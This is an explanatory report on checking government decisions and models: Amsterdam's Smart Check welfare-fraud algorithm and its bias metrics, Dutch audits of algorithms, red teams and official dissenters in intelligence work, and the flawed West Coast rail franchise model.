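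The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so suspicious cases were overrepresented in the data. The labels also depended on officials' judgement. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, warned about using such data. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to wrongly link that group with fraud.

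### Measuring and correcting bias

Fairness has many definitions, and the same model can pass one fairness test and fail another. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the city's model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
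| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Of the four measures, all but the third suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The third suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure, the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that the groups should share equally.

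This is a sensible choice, but it has a price. Suppose the city had removed enough wrongful flags to bring the non-Dutch figure down to 13.70% and changed nothing else. It would then have flagged 49.06% of non-Dutch applicants, and the share of those flags that were wrong would have been

13.70 ÷ 49.06 ≈ 28%,

compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. The two groups would be equal on the city's measure and further apart than before on the third one. When the true rate of errors differs between groups, improving one measure tends to make another worse.

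The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few governments do before introducing such a system, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

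To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly removed the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. The city did not try to correct other biases, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

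In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the results meant that "we could continue the process".

### What experts and welfare recipients said

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led them to use fewer characteristics and drop age. But after two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It added that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

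De Koning thought the council would never have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group". Its members had reason for strong feelings, since they or people they represented might be investigated. They also knew things the experts probably did not, such as what it is like to wait for a payment while an official checks your paperwork. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, later said that the risk of discrimination was one reason the council opposed the pilot. The council had objected two months before the city's data scientists first ran the model and found bias.

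The council was an independent but weak check. Its members had their own knowledge and did not work for the welfare department, but the city could ignore their advice and did. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on a city website, lists Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and credits the council with "valuable input", but does not mention that the council wanted the project stopped. The city abolished the council in January 2024, saying that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. The short explanation in Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) does not link the decision to Smart Check. In it, the city promises a new system and, until then, consultation with organisations that represent recipients.

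Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, also objected. He pointed out that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot between June and August, while the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, dates it between April and July. For the first time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. Before that happened, an enforcement officer checked whether the flag was justified, and another official made the final decision on the application.

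The model flagged more people than the city had expected, and its flags were about as likely to be right as caseworkers' flags. Its bias had also changed direction.

| Who or what selected | Wrongful flags by nationality | Wrongful flags by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More for Dutch people | More for women |
| First model | 30% more likely for non-Dutch people | 14% more likely for men |
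| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Still more for men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | More for Dutch people | 22% more likely for women |

Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra flags. The model had learned from cases in which errors were common, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

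Some of the gap between women and men may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. With those numbers, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. A pilot of this size can reveal a large bias, but it provides very little evidence about the small groups that worried de Zwart.

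The pilot was still a much better test than the earlier ones because it used new applicants. The city appears to have judged the corrected model on the same applications that had exposed the bias, which could have made the correction look more effective than it was. But like the earlier tests, the pilot relied on city investigators to decide which flags were wrong. If they were harder on one group, the measurements would understate the harm to that group.

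The sources disagree about whether the pilot included a direct comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city had no caseworker results for the same applicants and could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier performance. A parallel review would have taken more staff time but allowed a clearer comparison.

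### Why the city stopped

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted to keep testing and refining it for perhaps 12 months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

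Another year of work might have produced a fair model, or one that passed by luck, since a team that adjusts and retests often enough will eventually get a good result. The city could have reduced this risk by setting the required results in advance and allowing only one more test, on new applicants.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total was less than the savings it had projected for three months, so the trial was a reasonable risk if the project itself was acceptable. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the money could have paid for more staff to deal with people in person.

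Stopping also meant going back to caseworkers whom the city had found biased against women and Dutch people, the same groups that did worst in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, thought the city had avoided an uncomfortable problem. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### Would an accurate model have been acceptable?

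Better pilot results would have answered the complaint that Smart Check performed badly, but not the objection from the Participation Council and de Zwart that the city should not use such a model at all.

The council's point about proportion depends partly on accuracy. Out of 1,000 applications, 3% fraud means 30 cases. A system that flags 7% of applicants selects 70 people, so at least 40 of them are not fraudsters, even if the system finds every fraud. A perfect model would flag only the 30, and nobody honest would face an investigation. (The model also looked for honest mistakes, which would make the number of justified flags higher.)

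De Zwart's main objection would apply even to a perfect model. He doubts that a government may use data about people's past to judge their future behavior, which he considers fundamentally unpredictable. Amnesty International takes a similar view of the practice in general, and its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling "a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality" in its subtitle. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

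The city's best reply is that it has to choose which applicants to investigate somehow. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone equally but was very intrusive. Choosing people at random would avoid profiling, but about 97% of those investigated would not be fraudsters. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why governments hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. That is a fair question about bias, but it doesn't address the objections of people who oppose profiling by caseworkers too. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

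Different reviewers are suited to these two disputes. Data scientists can measure error rates, and a pilot can show whether those rates hold for new applicants. Neither can establish whether residents should have to accept being scored. People who may be scored can raise that question, and elected politicians can settle it. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only after years of work, in the month the pilot was due to start, and IJmker felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

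In the autumn of 2023, Amsterdam's audit office examined the city's rules for algorithms and three algorithms in use under them, and found that the rules adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks. It recommended that the mayor and aldermen make decisions about fairness themselves and discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is unbiased. The mayor and aldermen accepted this in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) and promised that high-risk algorithms would come to them for approval. Under this arrangement, a politician would have reviewed Smart Check much earlier, but the people it scored still would not have been consulted.

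### How unusual was Amsterdam?

Amsterdam did more testing than most Dutch public bodies whose algorithms have been audited. Rotterdam used a model to detect welfare fraud until 2021, when it suspended the model after a critical outside review, the Pulitzer Center reported. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

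The best evidence on central government comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the court tested nine algorithms against a published list of risks. The list covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security, and includes ethical questions in all four areas. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on at least one important point.

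Three of the nine algorithms passed and six failed. The three that passed were technically simple. One finds the addresses for traffic fines, one helps assess medical fitness to drive, and one sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments. The algorithms for business support, rent benefit and state pensions failed mainly on IT security, since the organisations could not adequately show that only the right staff could access the data or change the algorithm. Those used by the police, the migration directorate and the agency for identity data failed on several points. The identity agency had outsourced software that checks passport photographs, without clear terms in the contract, and could not tell whether it still worked as intended. The police had not assessed the privacy risks of a system that predicts where crime will occur. In most of the nine cases, nobody ran a bias test,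 which is the kind of test that first exposed the problem in Amsterdam.

The auditors examined whether each organisation had its risks under control, so neither a pass nor a fail showed whether an algorithm's results were right. An opponent of profiling could still object to the signals about welfare payments, even though that algorithm passed.

The Court chose algorithms that it thought risky and had a large impact, so six failures out of nine do not mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail. It also left out pilots and systems that organisations had stopped, so its audit could not show how often a trial prevents a bad system from going into use.

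### What the national inventory found and missed

Two years later the Court carried out a broader but shallower review, asking 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years. They listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) gives the main results in English, and Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) has the details.

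Organisations reported a risk assessment for 132 (46%) of the 287 systems in use or under trial. They had made none for 81 (28%) and did not know whether there was one for 74 (26%). The usual headline, that more than half had no risk assessment, combines the last two figures, though some of the 74 may have been assessed. Some organisations said it was too early to assess an experiment. But a third of the systems that organisations rated high-risk also had no assessment. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisation did not know whether they met expectations.

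Stopping an AI system seems to be common, as 141 had ended. Organisations said 82 of these had performed as expected or better, so poor results were often not the reason. Some ended because nobody was available to develop them further.

A national auditor can find patterns that can't be seen in a single case. Three organisations used AI to compare fingerprints, and one rated its system as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. The different uses may justify the different ratings, but only someone who sees all three systems can ask whether they do. The Court also noticed that organisations have an incentive to choose a low rating, because a high one brings strict duties under the EU AI Act. Organisations rated 155 systems as minimal risk and 30 as high. The Court listed about two dozen methods of assessing risk, some of them only quick scans, with no common method for the whole government.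 In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government agreed that thorough assessments were important and pointed to existing tools.

The inventory's main weakness is that organisations supplied all the information themselves. The Court did not check that the lists were complete or read the 132 assessments to judge their quality. One organisation worried that suppliers might add AI to ordinary software without its knowledge, in which case it could not report it. The Court also excluded two categories: military and national security systems, and AI that officials used on their own initiative, such as ChatGPT on a private account. The second exclusion would have left out Tromsø's school plan.

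Public registers have similar gaps. Only 22 of the 433 systems appeared in the national Algorithm Register, though not all of them had to be registered. Smart Check is listed, but the city wrote the entry itself, and it is misleading. The city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after announcing the end of the pilot. The entry marks the algorithm as out of use, but still describes it as treating most groups more equally than the existing process and selecting applications better than staff, and gives no pilot results.

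Local auditors have found that written rules do not guarantee checks either. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) reports that staff in Utrecht do not always follow the city's rules for algorithms, so it is not always clear whether they have done enough to reduce the risks. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* reports that Rotterdam's audit office was much less critical when it examined algorithms there a second time than it had been in 2021. This suggests that repeated audits can bring some improvement.

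The national Court, the Algemene Rekenkamer, has also returned to an organisation that failed in 2022. It announced that for its 2025 audit it was examining algorithms at the police, as well as at Customs. Such audits test a few systems closely, while the inventory covered hundreds without testing any. The Court could combine the two approaches by reading a random sample of 30 of the 132 reported risk assessments, which should be enough to show whether worthless ones are common.

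## Red teams and official dissenters

Auditors usually examine an AI system after officials have started using it. Military and intelligence services appoint people to challenge a plan or an assessment while leaders are still discussing it, when it is easier to change. Some of these people have orders to object, while others re-examine the evidence and may end up agreeing with the plan or assessment. A leader who hears an objection needs to know which kind of challenger raised it.

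### Three methods

The simplest method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who reads the plan, works out what it assumes and presents the strongest case against it to the people who will decide. The decision-makers then answer the objections or change the plan. In 2007 Israeli officials told the United States about a building in Syria that they thought was a nuclear reactor. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, wrote in his memoir that "dedicated contrarians" received the data and had orders to argue that it was something else (quoted by Micah Zenko in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*). Hayden called the group a red team, but they were really devil's advocates because they had orders to reach a particular answer.

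A red team that attacks a plan plays a plausible opponent who wants it to fail. The team looks for the plan's weakest points, tries to exploit them in an exercise or for real, and reports what to fix first. Staff from the Department of Homeland Security did this when they tried to smuggle banned weapons and fake explosives through American airport checkpoints. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, Zenko said in a talk published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*. A smuggling test has a clear result, but a team attacking a plan to close schools could only argue about what might go wrong, such as whether the remaining schools would have room if the town grew.

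The third method is to have a second team judge the evidence independently. This team receives the same material as the first, preferably without the first team's conclusion. It lists the possible explanations and assesses how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Even impressive-looking evidence does not help to choose between explanations if it fits them all equally well. The second team then gives its own answer, and the two teams work out why their answers differ.

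A devil's advocate would object to any plan, so only the content of the objection can count against this one. But a second team is free to agree, so if it disagrees, that alone is a reason to re-examine the plan.

AI companies use "red teaming" in another sense. Their red teams test a model by attacking it, for instance with prompts meant to make it give dangerous instructions. A model could resist every attack and still supply a false reference for a consultation paper or leave the most important sentence out of a summary, so somebody has to test the plan itself to find those errors.

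### Does it matter whether the dissenter means it?

People generally make better decisions when somebody challenges them. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to the summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003). The comparison groups in this kind of research often receive an expert's advice and no argument against it. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that groups also do better with dialectical inquiry, in which one side builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two sides debate.

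The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a dissenter has to be sincere. Each participant considered a compensation case and read scripted arguments attributed to three other people. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third also agreed in some sessions and argued for a high award in others. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical for both groups, as Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) explains, so any difference between the groups had to come from what participants believed about the dissenter.

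Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, and did not explore the alternatives the way people do when a dissenter is sincere.

In a follow-up experiment, Nemeth's team measured the number and quality of a group's solutions. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was hidden, one known to agree with the position they argued, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, even the one known to believe the argument, which suggests that the assigned role was part of the problem. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. A minister who asks the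 department's best-known sceptic to "play devil's advocate" may therefore be weakening the most useful objection in the room.

An experiment with 201 employees and managers, some from public organisations, had a similar result. The researchers put them in groups of three, where either everyone preferred the same option at the start or one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

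These findings are compatible with Schwenk's. A devil's advocate is better than no challenge, and a sincere dissenter is better still. But someone ordered to object can do so without seeming disloyal, an advantage that would be hard to detect in an experiment, where nobody has a career to protect. Zenko says that people in hierarchies rarely voice their doubts, partly because they fear retaliation but mostly because they think speaking up is pointless. The best arrangement is probably to find people who already have doubts, protect them, and let them speak for themselves.

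### Who was in the Abbottabad compound?

In September 2010 the CIA told President Obama about a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where an important terrorist might be hiding. By the following spring its analysts thought that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was probably living there. They had footage of a tall man who walked behind the walls and never left, but nobody had identified him. The compound could also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

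Officials used all three methods before they acted. The CIA's analysts had to start again and argue that the man was not bin Laden, and analysts from other agencies then made their own assessments, according to HuffPost's review of Peter Bergen's book on the search. Officials also examined whether Pakistani forces might interrupt a raid. "We'd red-teamed that issue to death," CIA director Leon Panetta said, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Osama bin Laden’s Death One Month Later*. That exercise tested the raid plan and could not show who lived in the house. Late in the process, Obama asked Mike Leiter, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, to review the CIA's intelligence.

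The estimates that reached Obama differed widely.

| Who | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| The leader of the CIA team searching for him | 95% |
| Most people at one meeting | About 80% |
| Leon Panetta | 60–80% |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% |
| The red team | 30% or 40% in some accounts, 40–60% in another |

Most of these figures come from a discussion in March 2011, as described in books that *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) drew on. The range of 40–60% comes from Admiral William McRaven, who planned the raid. He recalled in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that Leiter gave it to Obama in the last week of April. The accounts may describe different reviews. To maintain secrecy, officials wrote almost nothing down, and McRaven acknowledges that he may not remember the order of events clearly.

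When McRaven heard the figure of 40%, he thought the mission would not go ahead. But Obama ordered the raid on 29 April, a day after a final meeting with his advisers.

Nobody seems to have combined the estimates for him. He complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and described the odds as fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser, who study decision-making, argue that a range of estimates always implies a single number. If four of the estimates are equally credible, it is their average:

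(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) ÷ 4 ≈ 69%.

They conclude that Obama gave the lowest estimates too much weight. The economist John Kay disagrees with their reading of the remark. He argues that Obama was deciding without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and did not mean that he had worked out the odds (Kay, *The Point Of Probabilities*).

Friedman and Zeckhauser also think the red team's estimate deserved less weight than the others, because its members had orders to be sceptical. Giving it half weight would raise the average to 73%, and leaving it out would raise the average to 78%. But this adjustment is right only if the team had such orders. McRaven remembers Obama asking Leiter to review the intelligence, and the Associated Press (2011) described the team as taking a fresh look at it. A team with those instructions is giving its honest opinion, and its estimate might even deserve more weight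 than the 95% from the leader of the search, who had a much greater stake in the answer. A president who hears the red team's estimate of 40% therefore needs to know what the team was asked to do.

The team's reasoning was probably more useful than its estimate. The Associated Press reported that its members doubted bin Laden would risk having as many visitors as the compound received. Other officials could examine that point, but they could do little with just a disagreement between 40% and 80%. Morell said everyone was "looking at the same things" and differed mainly because of past experience. His own experience included the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Averaging the estimates could not supply the missing evidence, and Panetta thought the CIA was unlikely to learn much more soon.

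The exercise did not change Obama's decision to act, though it must have made it harder to treat 95% as the agreed view. Doubt about who was in the compound also affected the choice between a raid and an air strike. Admiral Mike Mullen, the country's most senior officer, favoured a raid because a strike might leave no body to prove they had got the right man (Perry, in *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*). That argument becomes stronger as leaders become less certain of a target's identity. The accounts do not show that the red team changed anyone's mind about the choice, but a leader can take doubt into account when choosing how to act without first settling whose estimate is right.

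Bin Laden was there, and the raid killed him. The outcome does not show that the red team judged badly, since something with a 40% chance happens two times in five. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in a later paper, it does not show that the raid was a reasonable risk either.

### How Team B was chosen

The value of a second team also depends on who chooses it. In 1976 a board of outside advisers to the American president wanted someone to test the CIA's estimates of Soviet military power. George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, agreed over the objections of his top analysts. Military Wiki's *Team B* describes 16 outside experts with access to highly classified data, working in three panels. One panel studied Soviet low-altitude air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, Soviet objectives.

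Pipes's panel concluded that American intelligence had consistently underestimated Soviet ambitions. The panel described its report as "an alternative view" and part of "an experiment in competitive analysis". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of the report.

The panel's members had mostly made up their minds beforehand, so whoever selected them could have predicted the report. Paul Warnke, an arms control official, wrote that all the members had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm", according to Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*. The historian Anne Cahn added that they had already stated their main conclusions in public.

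Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that specialists are evenly divided over Soviet intentions, and that an official picks seven at random. The chance that all seven take the more alarming view is

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%.

Unanimity on a random panel would be strong evidence that specialists were not evenly divided. But if the official picks seven people because they take the alarming view, their agreement adds no evidence, and seven signatures count for no more than one. They may still have good arguments.

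Warnke was less critical of outsiders studying Soviet capabilities. A missile's accuracy is a physical fact, and better data can eventually show which team was closer. Another country's intentions are much harder to establish, so reviewers' existing beliefs influence the answer more. Those beliefs also influence reviews of many government plans. Different reviewers would count about the same number of empty desks in Tromsø's schools, but a panel of rural head teachers would probably disagree with a panel of accountants about whether small schools are worth keeping.

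A one-sided panel can still identify a real problem. In the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a commentator called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but thought the panel's main complaint was "close to the mark", because the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that some of the faults the panel identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation, persist today. The dispute continued after the exercise ended, and when a Senate committee reported on it in 1978, senators including Gary Hart and Daniel Patrick Moynihan attached separate views (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*).

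The CIA could have learned more from a panel with members from both sides who wrote down exactly where they disagreed. It would also have helped if someone with no stake in the result had picked the members. The agency's own analysts would have been a poor choice to do this because they had opposed the exercise.

### Israel's official dissenters

In October 1973 Egypt surprised Israel with an attack that Israeli military intelligence had judged unlikely. The following year, on the advice of a committee of inquiry, military intelligence created a department to check and contradict its own assessments. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase that Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas* translates as "the opposite turned out to be true". English-language reports usually call the department the Devil's Advocate Unit.

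Fifty years after that failure, the unit's head challenged another settled belief, that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, did not want a war. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it disliked seeing Israel and Saudi Arabia move towards normal relations and its rival, the Palestinian Authority, show signs of recovery. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September 2023, spoke at an annual strategy session on the 26th, and made his case to the head of military intelligence at a weekly debate on the 27th. The papers went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government, according to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Hamas attacked on 7 October.

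This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when he had strong reason to present his warnings favorably. But many people had received the papers he described and could easily have contradicted him.

His warning was right about the main question, but the published parts do not describe the attack that came. They predict a confrontation, which could have meant rockets or a clash at the border fence, and Israel had dealt with both before. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military's own inquiries found that the main failure, shared by the army, the domestic security service and the politicians, was that they never considered a mass invasion. A general who fully accepted the unit's argument would still not have known to prepare for one.

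The unit may also have lacked the evidence to be more precise. The inquiries found that Hamas had come close to invading three times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, and that Israeli intelligence learned of this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had focused for years on senior Hamas leaders and did not follow lower-ranking commanders. Dissenters who work from the same reports as everyone else can reinterpret them, but they won't know what the collectors missed.

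Lower-ranking staff gave more specific warnings. Lawfare describes a young non-commissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on Israeli communities. Women who watched the border reported practice attacks on tanks and attempts to knock out cameras. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200 known as "V", who may be the same non-commissioned officer, wrote to senior colleagues that "the sword is coming". According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." These were sincere dissenters, the kind that Nemeth's experiments favour, and they had first-hand evidence, but their superiors still dismissed them.

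So the official dissenter could reach the country's leaders but, as far as the published parts show, had few details to give them, and the sergeant and observers who had details could not reach the leaders. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* blames the practice of passing on single reports without context and a hierarchy that showed little respect for women and junior staff. It cites a former head of the dissent unit, who thinks a strategic warning must draw on every kind of source. A unit with the job and the staff to collect doubts from junior ranks might have brought those details to the leaders.

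A unit that must always argue against the prevailing view is also easy to ignore. Suppose the unit writes 50 dissenting papers a year and the prevailing view is correct in 49 of those cases. A busy general who ignores every paper will be right 98% of the time, and will probably come to think of this as good judgement. The unit could reduce this problem by stating how confident it is in each objection, and by sometimes reporting that it looked for a good objection and found none.

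Warnings also failed to get through on the last night. Ynetnews reported that commanders explained away five signs. Nobody briefed the head of the air force, and the head of military intelligence knew of the signs but did not join the discussion about them. The army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, later appointed outside experts to examine why the military had failed to act on its intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *Israeli Intelligence Flagged*).

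### What British officials are told to do

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), which was still in circulation in April 2026 (WiredGov, *Red Teaming Handbook*, 2026), offers practical advice to all government departments. It defines red teaming as the "independent application" of critical-thinking techniques to help someone make a better decision. Planners can use these techniques when they gather information, interpret it, choose an option and work out how to carry it out. In particular, the advice is meant to counter the influence of people in authority and the pull of agreement within a group, both of which the police officers who filled the Birmingham meetings exerted.

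Earlier editions focused on formal red teams from outside the planners' group. The ministry moved away from these in the 2021 edition because they take time to set up, often cost more than the budget allows, and may be too slow for fast-moving events. It now encourages officials to adopt a "red team mindset" by using quick techniques on their own work every day. For complex problems, it still recommends slower methods, which can take several hours and work best with a separate team.

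This is realistic about how little time officials have, but an official who questions the assumptions in their own draft is doing quality assurance on their own work. That is a good habit, though it conflicts with the word "independent" in the ministry's definition. Zenko's motto is "you cannot grade your own homework". The slower methods also take little staff time for a decision that affects thousands of families, since a team of four that spends half a day on a plan uses about 16 hours.

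The ministry also has a standing office for this work, the Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which advises the Defence Secretary independently, according to the UK Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). This gives the office a senior sponsor, which Zenko, who interviewed over 200 people for his book, considers the most important condition for success. Without one, a red team does not get the access or money it needs, and nobody reads its work. Zenko also warns that planners ignore a red team that is too far from them, and that a team too close to them starts to think as they do.

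A red team can do its job well and still have little effect. In another talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko describes the team that the American aviation regulator set up after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. In the 1990s its members smuggled forbidden items past airport security almost wherever they tried, and reported this to their superiors. The regulator could fine the airlines, but arbitration reduced the fines to almost nothing, and little changed before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zenko accepts that acting on the reports might not have prevented those attacks.

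### Trying this on an AI-assisted plan

There seem to be few public accounts of red teams examining AI-assisted government plans. The public accounts of Tromsø's school plan, South Africa's AI policy and the Birmingham ban do not mention one. Defence and intelligence services do much of this work in secret, so there may be more of it than outsiders know.

The Birmingham case shows what each method could have added. A devil's advocate arguing for the visiting supporters would have had a reason to ask how their trips to other cities had gone. A red team attacking the police's plan might have started with the local people who were threatening the visitors. A second team with the original Dutch reports could have seen that the man in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. Someone still had to look up the match against West Ham to find that it was invented. None of these methods would necessarily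 have prompted that check, because the match looked like a simple fact and people testing an argument tend to concentrate on the reasoning.

A second team should work from the original documents, not the AI-written summary the first team used. It also needs the prompts and replies, so that it can see which claims started with a chatbot. Having a chatbot play devil's advocate, as some experimenters have done, could save officials time, but everyone in the room would know that the dissent was not sincere.

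Whoever sets up the team should also print its instructions at the top of its report. Readers would then know whether the members were told to object or were free to agree. This is still unclear for the red team that gave Obama its estimate in 2011.

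## Independent analysis units and the checking of models

Governments usually assemble a red team for a single decision, but they need permanent reviewers and rules for analysis they produce regularly, such as budget forecasts and the models behind large contracts. Britain's rules for checking models grew out of a railway competition that collapsed in 2012, a decade before officials had access to chatbots.

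### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that First, a transport company, would take over the trains on the West Coast Main Line from Virgin. On 3 October the department cancelled the competition for the contract because it had found serious flaws in its own handling of the bids. The government agreed to repay the costs of all four bidders, an estimated £40 million, according to Out-Law.

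The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) sets out what went wrong. Its author, Sam Laidlaw, was a non-executive member of the department's board, so he was not a complete outsider, but a law firm and an accounting firm helped him, and he did not soften his criticism of the department.

The trouble centred on a loan. A company that runs a rail franchise has little money of its own and may collapse if passengers stay away, so the department could require its owners to promise the company a loan. Officials had a model for working out the size of the loan, which simulated 500 possible economic futures. The department wanted a loan big enough that the franchise would default in no more than 22 of them, or 4.4%.

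The model converted its figures into 2010 prices and did not convert the results back, but officials read the results as ordinary cash amounts. At 3% inflation, for example, £100 million in 2024 is worth about £66 million in 2010 prices, so a department that asked for £66 million would be about a third short. The accountants estimated that this mistake understated the loans by about 50%. The mistake is easy to make, and the inquiry itself reversed the two kinds of price in one of its summary findings.

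The department also used two different assumptions about how strongly rail revenue follows the economy. If the economy is 5% smaller than expected, revenue falls by about 7% under the model's assumption and about 9% under the one in the guidance for bidders. That difference matters a lot to a company with thin margins. Under the guidance's assumption, the franchise could have defaulted in about 30% of the 500 futures with the loans the department asked for.

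The competition would have failed even if the arithmetic had been correct, because the committee that set the loans did not follow the published method. It used its own judgement and chose £190 million for First and £40 million for Virgin. Officials then told a minister that the loan had been calculated to hold the chance of default at 4.4%.

### The reviews that looked elsewhere

In November 2011 a "hostile review" of the competition, a kind of red team, examined the plans for stations, services and the commercial offer, but Laidlaw found no evidence that it had considered the loan. The department's internal auditors wanted to carry out their own review during the competition. Officials objected that time and staff were short and that others, including the Treasury and a team of outside reviewers, would be checking it anyway. The auditors agreed to wait until after the award and look for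 lessons then. In July 2012 the outside reviewers gave the competition a "green" rating without examining how the department had set the loans, and senior officials relied heavily on that rating.

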